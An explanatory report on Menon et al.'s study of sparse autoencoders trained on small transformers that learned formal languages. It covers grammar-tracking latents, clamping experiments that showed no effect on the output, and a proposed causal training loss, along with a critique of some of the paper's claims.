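# Menon et al. (2024) on sparse autoencoders and formal-language models

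## Sparse autoencoders and the formal languages used to test them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal activity of a larger one as a list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope each number will stand for something a person can name. During 2023 and 2024, SAEs became one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on small language models trained on text whose rules were fully known. Some of the numbers closely tracked the grammar, but changing the ones they tested did not change the models' output.

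Menon and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 15 October 2024 and revised it three times, the last time on 5 February 2025. In December 2024 they gave a talk on it at the NeurIPS workshop *Foundation Model Interventions*, which covered controlling models by changing their internal activity, and where it won the best-paper award. The final version appeared in April 2025 as a long paper at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

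### How an SAE works

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of blocks. These numbers, called activations, are hard to interpret because a single number often stands for more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues suspected superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or weighted combination of neurons. This works because only a few concepts are present in any one stretch of text.

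Researchers use an SAE to undo this packing. Its first layer, the encoder, multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. This gives the code $z$, and each entry of the code is a latent. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

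Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions, each weighted by its latent. The code usually has more entries than $x$, so it can represent more concepts than there are neurons. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$.

A low error is not enough to make the code readable, since a code as long as the input can carry the input across in the same tangled form. Training therefore has to enforce sparsity as well. The older way is L1 regularization, which adds the summed size of the latents to the loss:

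$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Suppose there is only one latent, its decoder direction has length one, and the reconstruction is best when the latent's value $z$ equals $a$. With the penalty $\lambda z$, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore switches off weak latents, as intended, but it also shrinks all the strong ones by the same amount, $\lambda/2$.

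This shrinkage was one reason Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with top-k regularization. They kept the $k$ largest latents, set the rest to zero and trained on reconstruction error alone. With this method, the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of finding a suitable $\lambda$ by trial. At equal sparsity, the top-k SAEs reconstructed activations better than the standard L1 ones, and the team at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, later applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens can use more latents than others. Recent work still uses plain top-k, including *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models that adopts it to avoid the shrinkage.

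### What researchers believed by mid-2024

In this report, a feature is a latent whose activity matches a concept that a person can name. (Bricken and colleagues and much of the early literature called every latent a feature.) The case that such features matter to how the model works rested on two studies from the AI company Anthropic.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-block transformer and looked closely at an SAE with 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and the latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with a separate score for Arabic script. However, an SAE learns only from activations, not from their effect on the output, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the text that the network doesn't use. To test whether the model used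 this latent, the researchers changed its value. When they set it to zero, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, and when they held it at its maximum, the model became more likely to write Arabic.

The second study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The best-known latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers clamped it (fixed its value while the model ran) at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in program code. Clamping it high made Claude report an error in correct code, and clamping it far below zero made Claude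 predict the output that buggy code would have given without its bug.

Anthropic concluded in its public announcement that features "causally shape the model's behavior" and are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world.

The evidence at the time was limited. Templeton and colleagues had picked their first examples because they were easy to interpret, had clamped them far outside their usual range, and wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether features capture what the model computes. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected to the name of the bridge feature because the feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. The Arabic latent was in a model with one block, where a latent affects the output almost linearly. A deeper model has more blocks between the latent and the output, and nothing in SAE training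 makes those blocks respond to the latent.

### The warning from research on images

Computer vision researchers had already used autoencoders in a similar way, to look for disentangled representations, in which each underlying factor of an image, such as the position of an object, has its own component. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that it is impossible to determine from the images alone which representation is disentangled.

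Their theorem starts from two or more independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ that leave the distribution of the factors unchanged and yet mix them completely, in the sense that $\partial f_i/\partial u_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for all $i$ and $j$. The simplest example takes two independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, and rotates them by 45 degrees:

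$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose two independent standard normal factors are rotated so that each new factor depends on both old ones. The new factors are also independent and standard normal. An image generator that takes the new factors and first undoes the rotation will produce exactly the same images as the original generator. A method given only the images cannot tell the two generators apart, and a code that separates the factors of one will mix the factors of the other. The result therefore depends on the method's inductive bias, meaning how its design and settings select among solutions that fit equally well.

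To measure how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors, using six methods, six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without access to the true factors.

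None of this proves anything about SAEs, because the theorem allows any generator and any mixing function, whereas an SAE's decoder is linear. For linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian sources, some results show that the sources can be recovered. Sparsity is also an inductive bias, and perhaps a good one. But Gao and colleagues point out a failure specific to SAEs, in which an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could spread its latents densely over the activation space and reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, without learning any useful structure. Good reconstruction and sparsity scores therefore do not show that an SAE has found the right factors, and checking this requires knowing the factors in advance.

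### Three languages with known rules

Nobody has such a list for ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how strongly a concept is present in a passage and relied on another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade examples. Gao and colleagues checked their SAEs against 61 labelled classification tasks and acknowledged that this check depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

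Using a formal language, which is a set of strings defined exactly by rules, avoids much of this difficulty. Menon and colleagues generated their training text with probabilistic context-free grammars. Generation begins with a start symbol and replaces symbols according to the rules, choosing among the options with fixed probabilities, until only tokens remain. Because the rules are known, a researcher can work out what a correct generator must track at every token. The rules also determine what may come next, so the researcher can predict how the output should change if someone alters the model's record of its place in the string. The vision studies also had known factors, but a language model produces text token by token, so here the researcher can test both whether a latent matches a factor and whether the model uses it.

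| Language | Strings | Example | What a generator has to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | Matched brackets of two types | `( [ ] ) [ ]` | Which brackets are still open |
| Expr | Arithmetic with the operator first | `bin1 dig3 dig7` | How many expressions are still missing |
| English | Simple subject-verb-object sentences | `old dogs chase cats quickly` | Parts of speech and their place in the sentence |

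**Dyck-2** strings consist of round and square brackets. Every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, and pairs can't cross. The string `( [ ) ]` is invalid because its pairs cross, even though each opening bracket has a match. The depth of a string is the number of brackets still open. In the table's example, the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. A generator can use depth to determine whether it may stop, but to choose between a round and a square closing bracket, it also needs the type of the last bracket still open. This is usually tracked with a stack, a list from which the most recently added item is removed first.

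**Expr** consists of arithmetic expressions in prefix notation, which puts each operator before its arguments and needs no brackets or precedence rules. The operands are the digits 0 to 9. There are three unary, three binary and three ternary operators, written `un`, `bin` and `tern` with a number attached. A single counter can track whether an expression is complete. It holds the number of expressions still needed, so it starts at 1. A token that takes $n$ arguments adds $n - 1$ to the counter, because it supplies one needed expression and requires $n$ more. A digit takes no arguments, so it lowers the counter by 1. The string is complete when the counter reaches 0.

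Menon and colleagues used the unfinished string `un2 tern1 dig8 bin0 tern2 bin2 bin2 dig6 dig7 dig5` as one of their prompts. The counter takes the following values across the string.

| Token | Arguments | Change | Expressions still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 1 |
| `un2` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `tern1` | 3 | +2 | 3 |
| `dig8` | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| `bin0` | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| `tern2` | 3 | +2 | 5 |
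| `bin2` | 2 | +1 | 6 |
| `bin2` | 2 | +1 | 7 |
| `dig6` | 0 | −1 | 6 |
| `dig7` | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| `dig5` | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Four expressions are missing at the end. Counting the missing arguments of each operator also gives four. Both `bin2` operators have all their arguments, `tern2` lacks two, and `bin0` and `tern1` lack one each. Four digits would complete the string, as would four longer expressions. A model that has learned Expr should produce exactly four more expressions from this point, and if something inside the model holds the counter, altering it ought to change that number.

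**English** is a small fragment of the real language with six parts of speech, each containing ten words: nouns, pronouns, adjectives, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions. (The sentence in the table uses ordinary words to show a permitted pattern.) A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A noun phrase can be a pronoun, a noun, an adjective with a noun, or two noun phrases joined by a conjunction. A verb phrase is a verb with or without an object, and it can take an adverb or join with another verb phrase. The grammar leaves out agreement, relative clauses and word endings, but some of its rules are still strict. For example, only a noun can follow an adjective.

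Choosing what to look for involves some judgement even here. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that each language may have several equivalent descriptions, and that depth, counter and part of speech are the ones they find most intuitive. A network could follow the rules another way. They argue that this is unlikely for Expr, because their procedure for finding the points where exactly one expression is missing without keeping a counter is much more convoluted than counting. It has to jump ahead to the end of an operator's earlier arguments.

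### The models and their SAEs

Menon and colleagues trained transformers on each language. The models had two blocks, four attention heads and activation vectors of 128 numbers, and were trained for 70,000 iterations on freshly generated strings. More than 99% of the trained models' output was valid in their language, so if an SAE shows no trace of the grammar, the reason is unlikely to be that the model never learned it.

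The SAEs read the output of the first block, so the whole of the second block lies between a latent and the model's prediction. Their codes were one, two, four or eight times as long as the activation vector, or 128 to 1,024 latents, and each SAE trained for 5,000 iterations under either L1 or top-k regularization. The researchers also varied normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard size, in four ways:

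- no normalization
- normalized inputs and decoder directions, with a pre-bias (a learned vector that the SAE adds to its input and subtracts again after decoding)
- normalized inputs only
- normalized inputs and reconstructions.

These are the kind of settings that had swayed the results in vision, and varying them allowed a similar check on text.

The SAEs were not very sparse by the standards of the field. Several of the SAEs that Menon and colleagues searched for grammatical features had 1,024 latents and $k = 128$, so up to one latent in eight could be active on a token. In the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, the share was about one in 100,000. The model's activations were also 128 dimensions wide. Gao and colleagues had found that when $k$ comes close to the width of the activations, reconstruction becomes trivial, many latents are active much of the time, and the usual trends in SAE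 quality break down. The SAE with the Expr counter feature was sparser, with 256 latents and $k = 16$.

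## Latents that matched the grammar but did not change the output

Menon and colleagues looked for features by hand. Researchers often have a language model describe what each latent responds to, but the model may not have learned these grammars. The team therefore began with the quantities a generator has to track, such as depth, the counter and part of speech. They compared tokens on which a latent was active with tokens on which it was not, and proposed an explanation. They scored the explanation by the Pearson correlation between its predictions and the latent's activity, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

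Menon et al. searched only SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy, which is the share of the model's generated strings that are grammatical when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. If an SAE's reconstructions don't preserve the grammar, its latents are a poor guide to what the model has learned.

| Language | What the latent responds to | Correlation | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expr | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 | 256 latents, top-k, $k = 16$ |
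| Expr | Last token of the string | 0.984 | 1,024 latents, L1, $\lambda = 0.001$ |
| English | Adverbs | 0.999 | 1,024 latents, top-k, $k = 128$ |
| English | Adjectives | 0.985 | same settings |
| English | Verbs | 0.964 | same settings |
| English | Conjunctions | 0.932 | same settings |
| Dyck-2 | Empty stack for the first bracket type | 0.925 | same settings |
| Dyck-2 | Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 | same settings |
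| Dyck-2 | All brackets at depth 0, plus the first opening bracket and all closing brackets at depth 1 | 0.912 | same settings |
| Dyck-2 | Empty stack for the second bracket type | 0.814 | same settings |

Most of these scores are very high, but some were easier to reach. Each part of speech in the English grammar has its own ten words, so a latent can identify adverbs from the word alone. The counter latent in Expr is more impressive because it depends on the whole string so far, since the same digit can appear when one expression is missing or when six are. However, this latent only distinguishes strings missing one expression from strings missing any other number.

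The Dyck-2 depth latent also acts as a threshold, switching on at a depth of 11 in strings whose mean depth was 8.3. Menon and colleagues also describe latents whose value at an opening bracket, together with the depth, determines their value at the matching closing bracket. They take this as a sign that the model keeps some form of counter.

Menon et al. (2024) write that top-k SAEs contain a feature for every part of speech in the English grammar, but they give no scores for nouns or pronouns.

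### How much the training settings mattered

The next table gives the reconstruction accuracy, in percent, for each combination of language, sparsity method and normalization, averaged over several code lengths and several values of $k$ or $\lambda$.

| Language | Sparsity method | No normalization | Inputs and decoder directions, with pre-bias | Inputs only | Inputs and reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
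| Dyck-2 | L1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Dyck-2 | top-k | 49.27 | 3.48 | 50.02 | 0.06 |
| Expr | L1 | 33.31 | 6.50 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Expr | top-k | 99.88 | 69.14 | 99.76 | 0.0 |
| English | L1 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| English | top-k | 92.46 | 50.12 | 80.79 | 0.37 |

The share of strings that stayed grammatical depended heavily on the SAE settings. On English text without normalization, top-k SAEs kept 92% of strings grammatical on average, while L1 SAEs kept 0.3%. With top-k on Expr, normalizing the reconstructions as well as the inputs lowered the average from 99.76% to zero. Menon and colleagues compare this sensitivity to what Locatello and colleagues found for images.

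Menon et al. also write that no clear trend is visible across languages, regularization methods or normalization settings, but their figures contradict this. Top-k had the higher average in 11 of the 12 comparisons with L1, and in the remaining one both averages were below 0.5%. Normalizing both inputs and reconstructions brought all six averages below 1%. Among the top-k SAEs, the two best settings in all three languages were no normalization and normalized inputs alone, followed by normalized inputs and decoder directions, then normalized inputs and reconstructions. Only the L1 averages show no consistent pattern, and most are too close to zero to rank.

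The introduction also overstates the case against L1 by claiming that models trained this way "consistently fail to find interpretable features". The last-token latent in Expr came from an L1 SAE, and its correlation of 0.984 is higher than the counter latent's. The milder claim in the results section, that top-k SAEs tend to have more interpretable features, fits the evidence better.

Even the milder version partly reflects how the team searched. They inspected only SAEs that reconstructed well, and the averages suggest that few L1 SAEs did. The averages also combine SAEs trained with weak and strong penalties. The 33% average on Expr could mean that a third of the L1 SAEs worked almost perfectly and the rest failed, or that all of them worked poorly. A narrower range of $\lambda$ might therefore have made L1 look better.

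In top-k SAEs, the reconstruction loss after a fixed number of training steps fell as a power law of the number of latents (the code length), so each doubling of the number of latents cut the loss by about the same proportion.

### How clamping works

To test whether a model uses a latent, Menon and colleagues clamped it while the model generated text. They did the following at every token:

1. The transformer's first block processes the text as usual, and the SAE's encoder turns the block's output into the code $z$.
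2. The researchers overwrite one entry, $z_j$, with a chosen value $c$ and leave the other entries alone.
3. The decoder turns the altered code into a reconstruction.
4. The second block receives this reconstruction in place of the original activations, and the model predicts the next token from the result.

Because the decoder is linear, the effect of the clamp on the reconstruction is simple. If $w_j$ is the latent's decoder direction, the reconstruction changes from $\hat{x}$ to

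$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + (c - z_j)\,w_j$$

The output will change only if the second block responds to movement along $w_j$.

Holding the latent at the same value $c$ on every token removes the information it carried, since its value no longer varies between tokens. It also adds a constant signal. A high $c$, for example, amounts to marking every token as an adjective. A model that relied on the latent should make mistakes because of the missing information and drift in a predictable direction because of the false signal.

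To choose the values of $c$, the team found the largest value $v_{\max}$ that the latent reached in a sample of 1,280 strings. They then used 11 evenly spaced values:

$$c_i = -v_{\max} + \frac{i}{10}\cdot 2v_{\max}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 10$$

An SAE with a ReLU never produces a negative latent value, so clamping a latent to a negative value subtracts its direction from the activations. The researchers included negative values in case a latent worked in the opposite way to their explanation.

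### The two null results

For Expr, Menon and colleagues gave the model unfinished strings and clamped the counter latent to $-v_{\max}$, 0 or $v_{\max}$. They expected a high value to make the model stop after one more expression, however many were missing, and a low value to make it write more than one or stop at once. They would also have accepted the reverse, since they were unsure of the effect's direction.

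They show four prompts, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many under all three clamps. The latent should normally have been on at the end of the prompt that needed one more expression, and clamping it to zero switched it off. It should have been off at the end of the other three prompts, and clamping it to $v_{\max}$ switched it on. Neither change affected the number of expressions.

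In the English test, the team clamped the adjective latent to each of the 11 values while the model generated whole strings from a start marker. They measured how often each part of speech appeared and how many strings were grammatical. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, so if the model used this latent to recognize adjectives, a high value should have produced more nouns. The mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical strings barely changed.

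The latents for verbs, conjunctions and adverbs gave the same result. Menon and colleagues plotted these tests in an earlier version of the paper, but the final arXiv version has a broken reference in place of the figure.

These results show that a high correlation does not guarantee an effect on the output. The adverb latent had a correlation of 0.999 with its explanation, but clamping it had no visible effect. This supports the abstract's cautious claim that such latents "do not always" have a causal impact.

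Menon et al. make stronger claims elsewhere, writing in the introduction that the latents they identified "rarely" affect the output and in an appendix that "the bulk of features have no causal effects". The tests do not support a claim about most features, because they cover only five of the ten latents with published scores: the counter latent in Expr and four part-of-speech latents in English. The paper does not report clamping any Dyck-2 latent or the last-token latent in Expr.

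### Why a latent might have no effect

Menon and colleagues conclude that the counter latent appears to be "only correlational in nature". They did not test why the latents had no effect, but the grammars and the SAE settings suggest several possible reasons.

In the English SAEs, other latents may carry the same information as the clamped one. With $k = 128$, these SAEs can use enough independent directions on each token to build any activation vector, so the sparsity limit does little to make them represent a concept with a single latent. Clamping one latent does not change the others, because the encoder has already run. If several of them also indicate that a word is an adjective, the second block can still get the part of speech from them.

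Two other findings make this plausible. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes SAEs trained on two-block transformers that had learned the same English grammar. Parts of speech took up different numbers of dimensions in the activations, and top-k SAEs needed a different $k$ to reconstruct each of them well. A single latent has only one direction, so it cannot represent all of a concept that spans several dimensions. Menon and colleagues also found 15 adjective latents in an SAE trained with an additional loss term. They clamped groups of latents together in that SAE, but the paper describes no such test for the ordinary SAEs.

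Redundancy of this kind also occurs in large models, though not in every SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to a single vocabulary item, such as one word. They set these latents to zero in models with up to 9 billion parameters. This significantly lowered the item's logit, the model's raw score before conversion to a probability, in 178 of the 208 layers they tested across seven combinations of model and SAE. But in one family of top-k SAEs, the item recovered to within a factor of two of its original rank among the possible tokens 96–98% of the time. Other SAEs showed no such redundancy, including some trained with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function alone does not explain the difference and suspect the way the SAEs were trained. The use of top-k in the English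 SAEs therefore does not establish that they had redundant latents. Finding out would require clamping the related latents together.

Menon and colleagues counted expressions and parts of speech in the generated text, so they could have missed small effects that a finer measurement would detect. Deleting a latent can lower a token's score without changing which token the model writes. Such effects would be easiest to miss for Expr, because a model that almost always stops in the right place must give stopping there a probability close to 1. A modest change in that probability would not change the count of expressions.

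Redundancy explains the lack of mistakes better than the lack of drift. If other latents identify adjectives, the model can do without this one. But clamping it high also adds a false adjective signal to every token, and a model sensitive to that signal should still have written more nouns. The signal may have been too weak. The tests on formal languages stopped at one times the maximum, whereas Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents beyond their observed range to get interesting results, and typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. They suspected this was because they changed one latent at a time, while several related latents may be active together in ordinary text.

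The null results are therefore compatible with the Golden Gate Bridge result. A latent could have no effect on the output within its normal range and still control it at ten times its maximum. The normal range matters more for understanding how a model ordinarily works, because the model never produces the extreme values itself. A test at higher values would still have been useful for studying steering.

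The two experiments also differ in how they handle the SAE's reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues added this error back before continuing the run, so the later layers could still use information that the code had missed. Menon and colleagues left it out, so their second block received only what was in the code, and any duplicate information about adjectives must have been in the other latents.

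The redundancy objection applies less to the Expr SAE because it is much sparser. But the second block may not need a stored count. The reconstructions still have to indicate which token is at each position, and the second block's attention heads combine information from earlier positions, so the block could count the operators and digits again without the clamped latent.

The grammar is another reason to expect little effect from this latent. An unfinished Expr string always needs some number of complete expressions to finish it, and the grammar starts every expression with the same probabilities. The correct prediction for the next token is therefore the same whether one expression is missing or eight. The count changes the prediction only when it reaches zero and the string has to end. A model that detects when the count is zero can generate perfect Expr strings without treating a count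 of one differently from a count of two.

The second block could still use a count of one at the next token, by attending to it to determine whether a new digit had completed the string. But the first block may already have computed the new count, in which case the second block would not need the old one.

Clamping the latent for the last token of an Expr string, where the count reaches zero, would have been a more direct test. If the model uses this latent, clamping it high should make the model end strings early, and clamping it low should make it continue after the expression is complete.

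## The proposed causal loss and what it favours

After these null results, Menon and colleagues argued that SAE training should aim directly for latents that affect the model's output. They proposed an extra training term, the causal loss, adapted from an idea in computer vision.

### Weak supervision from related samples

The impossibility theorem on images assumes that a method is given single images, drawn independently of one another. Vision researchers later showed that pairs of related images can make the problem solvable. The two images must share some factors, but nobody has to label the factors. Researchers call this weak supervision.

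Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, give the example of a robot arm on film. Between two nearby frames, some joints move and others stay still. They proved that, under certain conditions, such pairs determine the factors up to their order and a rescaling of each. The proof requires knowing how many factors changed, but not which ones, and their practical algorithm estimates that number. The algorithm encodes both images, treats the entries that differ least as shared, and replaces each shared entry with an average of the two. They trained more than 15,000 models on five data sets and found that pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably.

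In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured over 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in video and found that most were small, with occasional large jumps. They proved that if the underlying factors change in this sparse way, pairs of neighbouring frames determine them up to order and sign.

The 45-degree rotation from the earlier example shows why this helps. If only $z_1$ changes, by an amount $\delta$, then both rotated factors change, each by $\delta/\sqrt{2}$. The absolute changes add up to $\delta$ for the original factors and $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$ for the rotated ones. A method that looks for sparse changes between frames can therefore distinguish the two descriptions, which is impossible from single images.

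Menon and colleagues based their approach on this use of video. They treat tokens from the same string as the related samples and assume these tokens share some underlying factors.

### How the loss works

The full training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = R + \alpha S + \beta C$$

Here $R$ is the usual reconstruction error, $S$ is the sparsity penalty and $C$ is the causal loss, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the last two. To define the causal loss, let $g$ stand for everything that happens after the code: the decoder, the second block and the final matrix that produces the logits. For each token, training then goes through these steps:

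1. The encoder computes the token's code, $l_1$.
2. Among the other tokens in the string, the procedure finds the one whose code, $l_2$, is nearest to $l_1$.
3. It draws a random weight $m$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two codes in that proportion.
4. It runs the mixed code through $g$ and compares the resulting logits with the same mixture of the two tokens' own logits.

The loss is the squared difference, averaged over the logits:

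$$C = \mathrm{MSE}\big(g(m\,l_1 + (1-m)\,l_2),\;\; m\,g(l_1) + (1-m)\,g(l_2)\big)$$

Menon and colleagues considered simply rewarding latents for changing the output as much as possible, but decided against it because the changes could be arbitrary, which would work against disentanglement. They chose the nearest token as the partner to keep each intervention small, so that even slight changes to a code would have effects.

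A one-dimensional example shows what the formula rewards. If the codes are 0 and 2 and the weight is 0.5, the mixed code is 1.

| $g(l)$ | Output of the mixture | Mixture of the outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l^2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $3l$ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (constant) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The loss is zero whenever $g$ runs in a straight line between the two codes, and Menon and colleagues describe it as an incentive for linearity. They do not discuss the case where $g$ is constant, which matters for the purpose of the loss. If a latent's direction has no effect on the second block's output, $g$ is constant along it and the latent incurs no causal loss, so the loss does not by itself require a causal effect. The reconstruction term stops $g$ from being constant everywhere, since different activations need different reconstructions, but it doesn't require each latent to have an effect.

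Pairing each token with its nearest neighbour also means that the loss mostly enforces linearity over short distances, whereas clamping a latent to its maximum can move a code a long way. For $g(l)=l^2$, the loss equals $m^2(1-m)^2(l_1-l_2)^4$, so halving the distance between the codes cuts the loss by a factor of 16.

The causal loss is less closely related to the vision methods than the shared name suggests. Those methods use a pair of images to decide which entries of the code should stay the same or change little. The causal loss has no such constraint, and one could compute it just as well for two unrelated tokens. The proofs about image pairs therefore do not guarantee that it will find the right factors.

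### Latents that changed the output

In SAEs trained on the English model with the causal loss, Menon and colleagues found latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. For each one, they worked out from the grammar what a high value should do:

- Only a noun can follow an adjective, so clamping adjective latents high should produce more nouns.
- Anything except another verb can follow a verb, so verb latents should make verbs rarer.
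- An adverb can precede only a conjunction, another adverb or the end of the string, so adverb latents should make conjunctions and adverbs more common.

Clamping had these effects, in contrast to the flat results from the ordinary SAEs.

Some of the contrast may come from how many latents the team clamped. The main causal-loss figure's caption describes a single adjective latent, as in the ordinary SAEs. But the appendix describes clamping random groups, from two latents up to the full set of 15 for adjectives, 5 for verbs and 13 for adverbs. Clamping groups of the same size in ordinary SAEs would show how much of the effect is due to the loss. The paper gives no value for $\beta$ and no correlation scores for the new latents.

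Once the mix of parts of speech moved noticeably away from normal, the share of grammatical strings dropped sharply. Menon and colleagues connect this with a 2021 result by Frederik Träuble and others. As they summarize it, when the underlying factors are correlated, a perfectly disentangled model fits the data less well than an entangled one, so training will not find the disentangled model without a strong inductive bias or some supervision. In the English grammar, the mix of parts of speech and grammatical correctness are correlated, and it is hard to change one without the other.

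A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that the researchers clamped the latents on every token, including tokens where the signal was false. If an adjective latent works perfectly and makes the model write a noun next, clamping it high throughout will also make the model write a noun after a noun, which the grammar never allows. Likewise, a verb latent that suppresses verbs will make sentences ungrammatical, because every sentence needs a verb. A latent with a real effect should therefore break the grammar under this test. Clamping the latent at a single position, where the grammar permits the change, would better test whether it can alter one thing and leave the rest intact.

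Menon and colleagues could not identify any interpretable latents in SAEs trained with the causal loss for Dyck-2 and Expr. The loss therefore did not repair the failed Expr experiment. They had found a counter latent for Expr in ordinary SAEs, but with the causal loss they had none to test.

### Why only some parts of speech

Menon and colleagues explain the pattern by the structure of the second block. Each block has two modules. Attention gathers information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Leaving out normalization, the second block computes

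$$B(x) = x + \mathrm{attn}(x) + \mathrm{MLP}(x + \mathrm{attn}(x))$$

Attention is strongly nonlinear, while the MLP has a single nonlinear step that is close to linear for large positive inputs. A loss that rewards linearity should therefore favour latents that act through the MLP. According to Menon and colleagues, adjectives, verbs and adverbs suit such latents, because each fixes what may follow regardless of context. But what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, and what can follow a conjunction depends on whether it joins noun phrases or verb phrases. Dyck-2 and Expr need a stack or a counter, which earlier research on transformers attributes to attention.

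This account fits the results, but the grammar fully supports it only for adjectives. Verbs and adverbs determine which parts of speech may follow, but not how likely each one is. Let $a$ be the probability that a verb phrase is a lone verb, and $e$ the probability that the grammar extends it with an adverb or a conjunction. After the first verb, the sentence should end with probability $a$. After a second verb joined to the first by a conjunction, this probability falls to $a(1-e)$, because the grammar could extend either the second verb phrase or the whole joined phrase. A perfect model would therefore need some context here too.

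The account also omits the first block, whose attention has already added context to the activations the SAE reads. Those activations could therefore indicate whether a noun is a subject, in which case the second block could use that information without attention.

For Expr, the linearity incentive suggests another reason, independent of attention. The model should end the string when the count of missing expressions reaches zero and treat all higher counts alike. Suppose the score for ending is 1 at a count of zero and 0 otherwise. Mixing the counts 0 and 2 equally gives a count of 1, where the score is 0, but the average of the two scores is 0.5. The causal loss would then be 0.25 even though the model behaves correctly. A latent that stored the count would incur this penalty, though an on-off latent for a count of zero might avoid it.

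Menon and colleagues tested their explanation by clamping an adjective latent to its maximum and recording how each part of the second block changed. They then added the changes to a normal run one at a time. The table shows how far the resulting predicted probabilities are from those of two reference runs, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A value near zero means the predictions almost match.

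| Change added to the normal run | Divergence from the normal run | Divergence from the clamped run |
|---|---|---|
| Direct term, $x$ | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Attention output | 0.000091 | 1.38 |
| MLP output | 1.29 | 0.0065 |
| MLP output, changing only the attention part of its input | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| MLP output, changing only the direct part of its input | 0.0048 | 1.53 |

The first three rows support the explanation. Changing the MLP's output alone reproduces nearly the whole effect of the clamp, and the other two changes have almost no effect.

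Menon and colleagues predicted that the latent would reach the MLP directly, so that changing the direct part of the MLP's input would match the clamped run and changing the attention part would leave the normal run intact. The last two rows, as printed in the arXiv versions, show the opposite. If the rows are labelled correctly, the latent works by altering what attention passes to the MLP, and the claim that the loss avoids attention is wrong. But Menon and colleagues write that the results are as they expected, so the labels of the two rows may have been swapped. Rerunning the experiment with their public code would show whether they were.

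Even with the labels swapped, the first row fits the explanation poorly. The direct term is exactly linear, so a preference for linearity should favour it over the MLP, yet it carries almost none of the effect. The test also covers only one adjective latent and has no comparison without the causal loss, so it cannot show that the loss created the preference for the MLP. This transformer may use the MLP to process adjectives with or without the causal loss.

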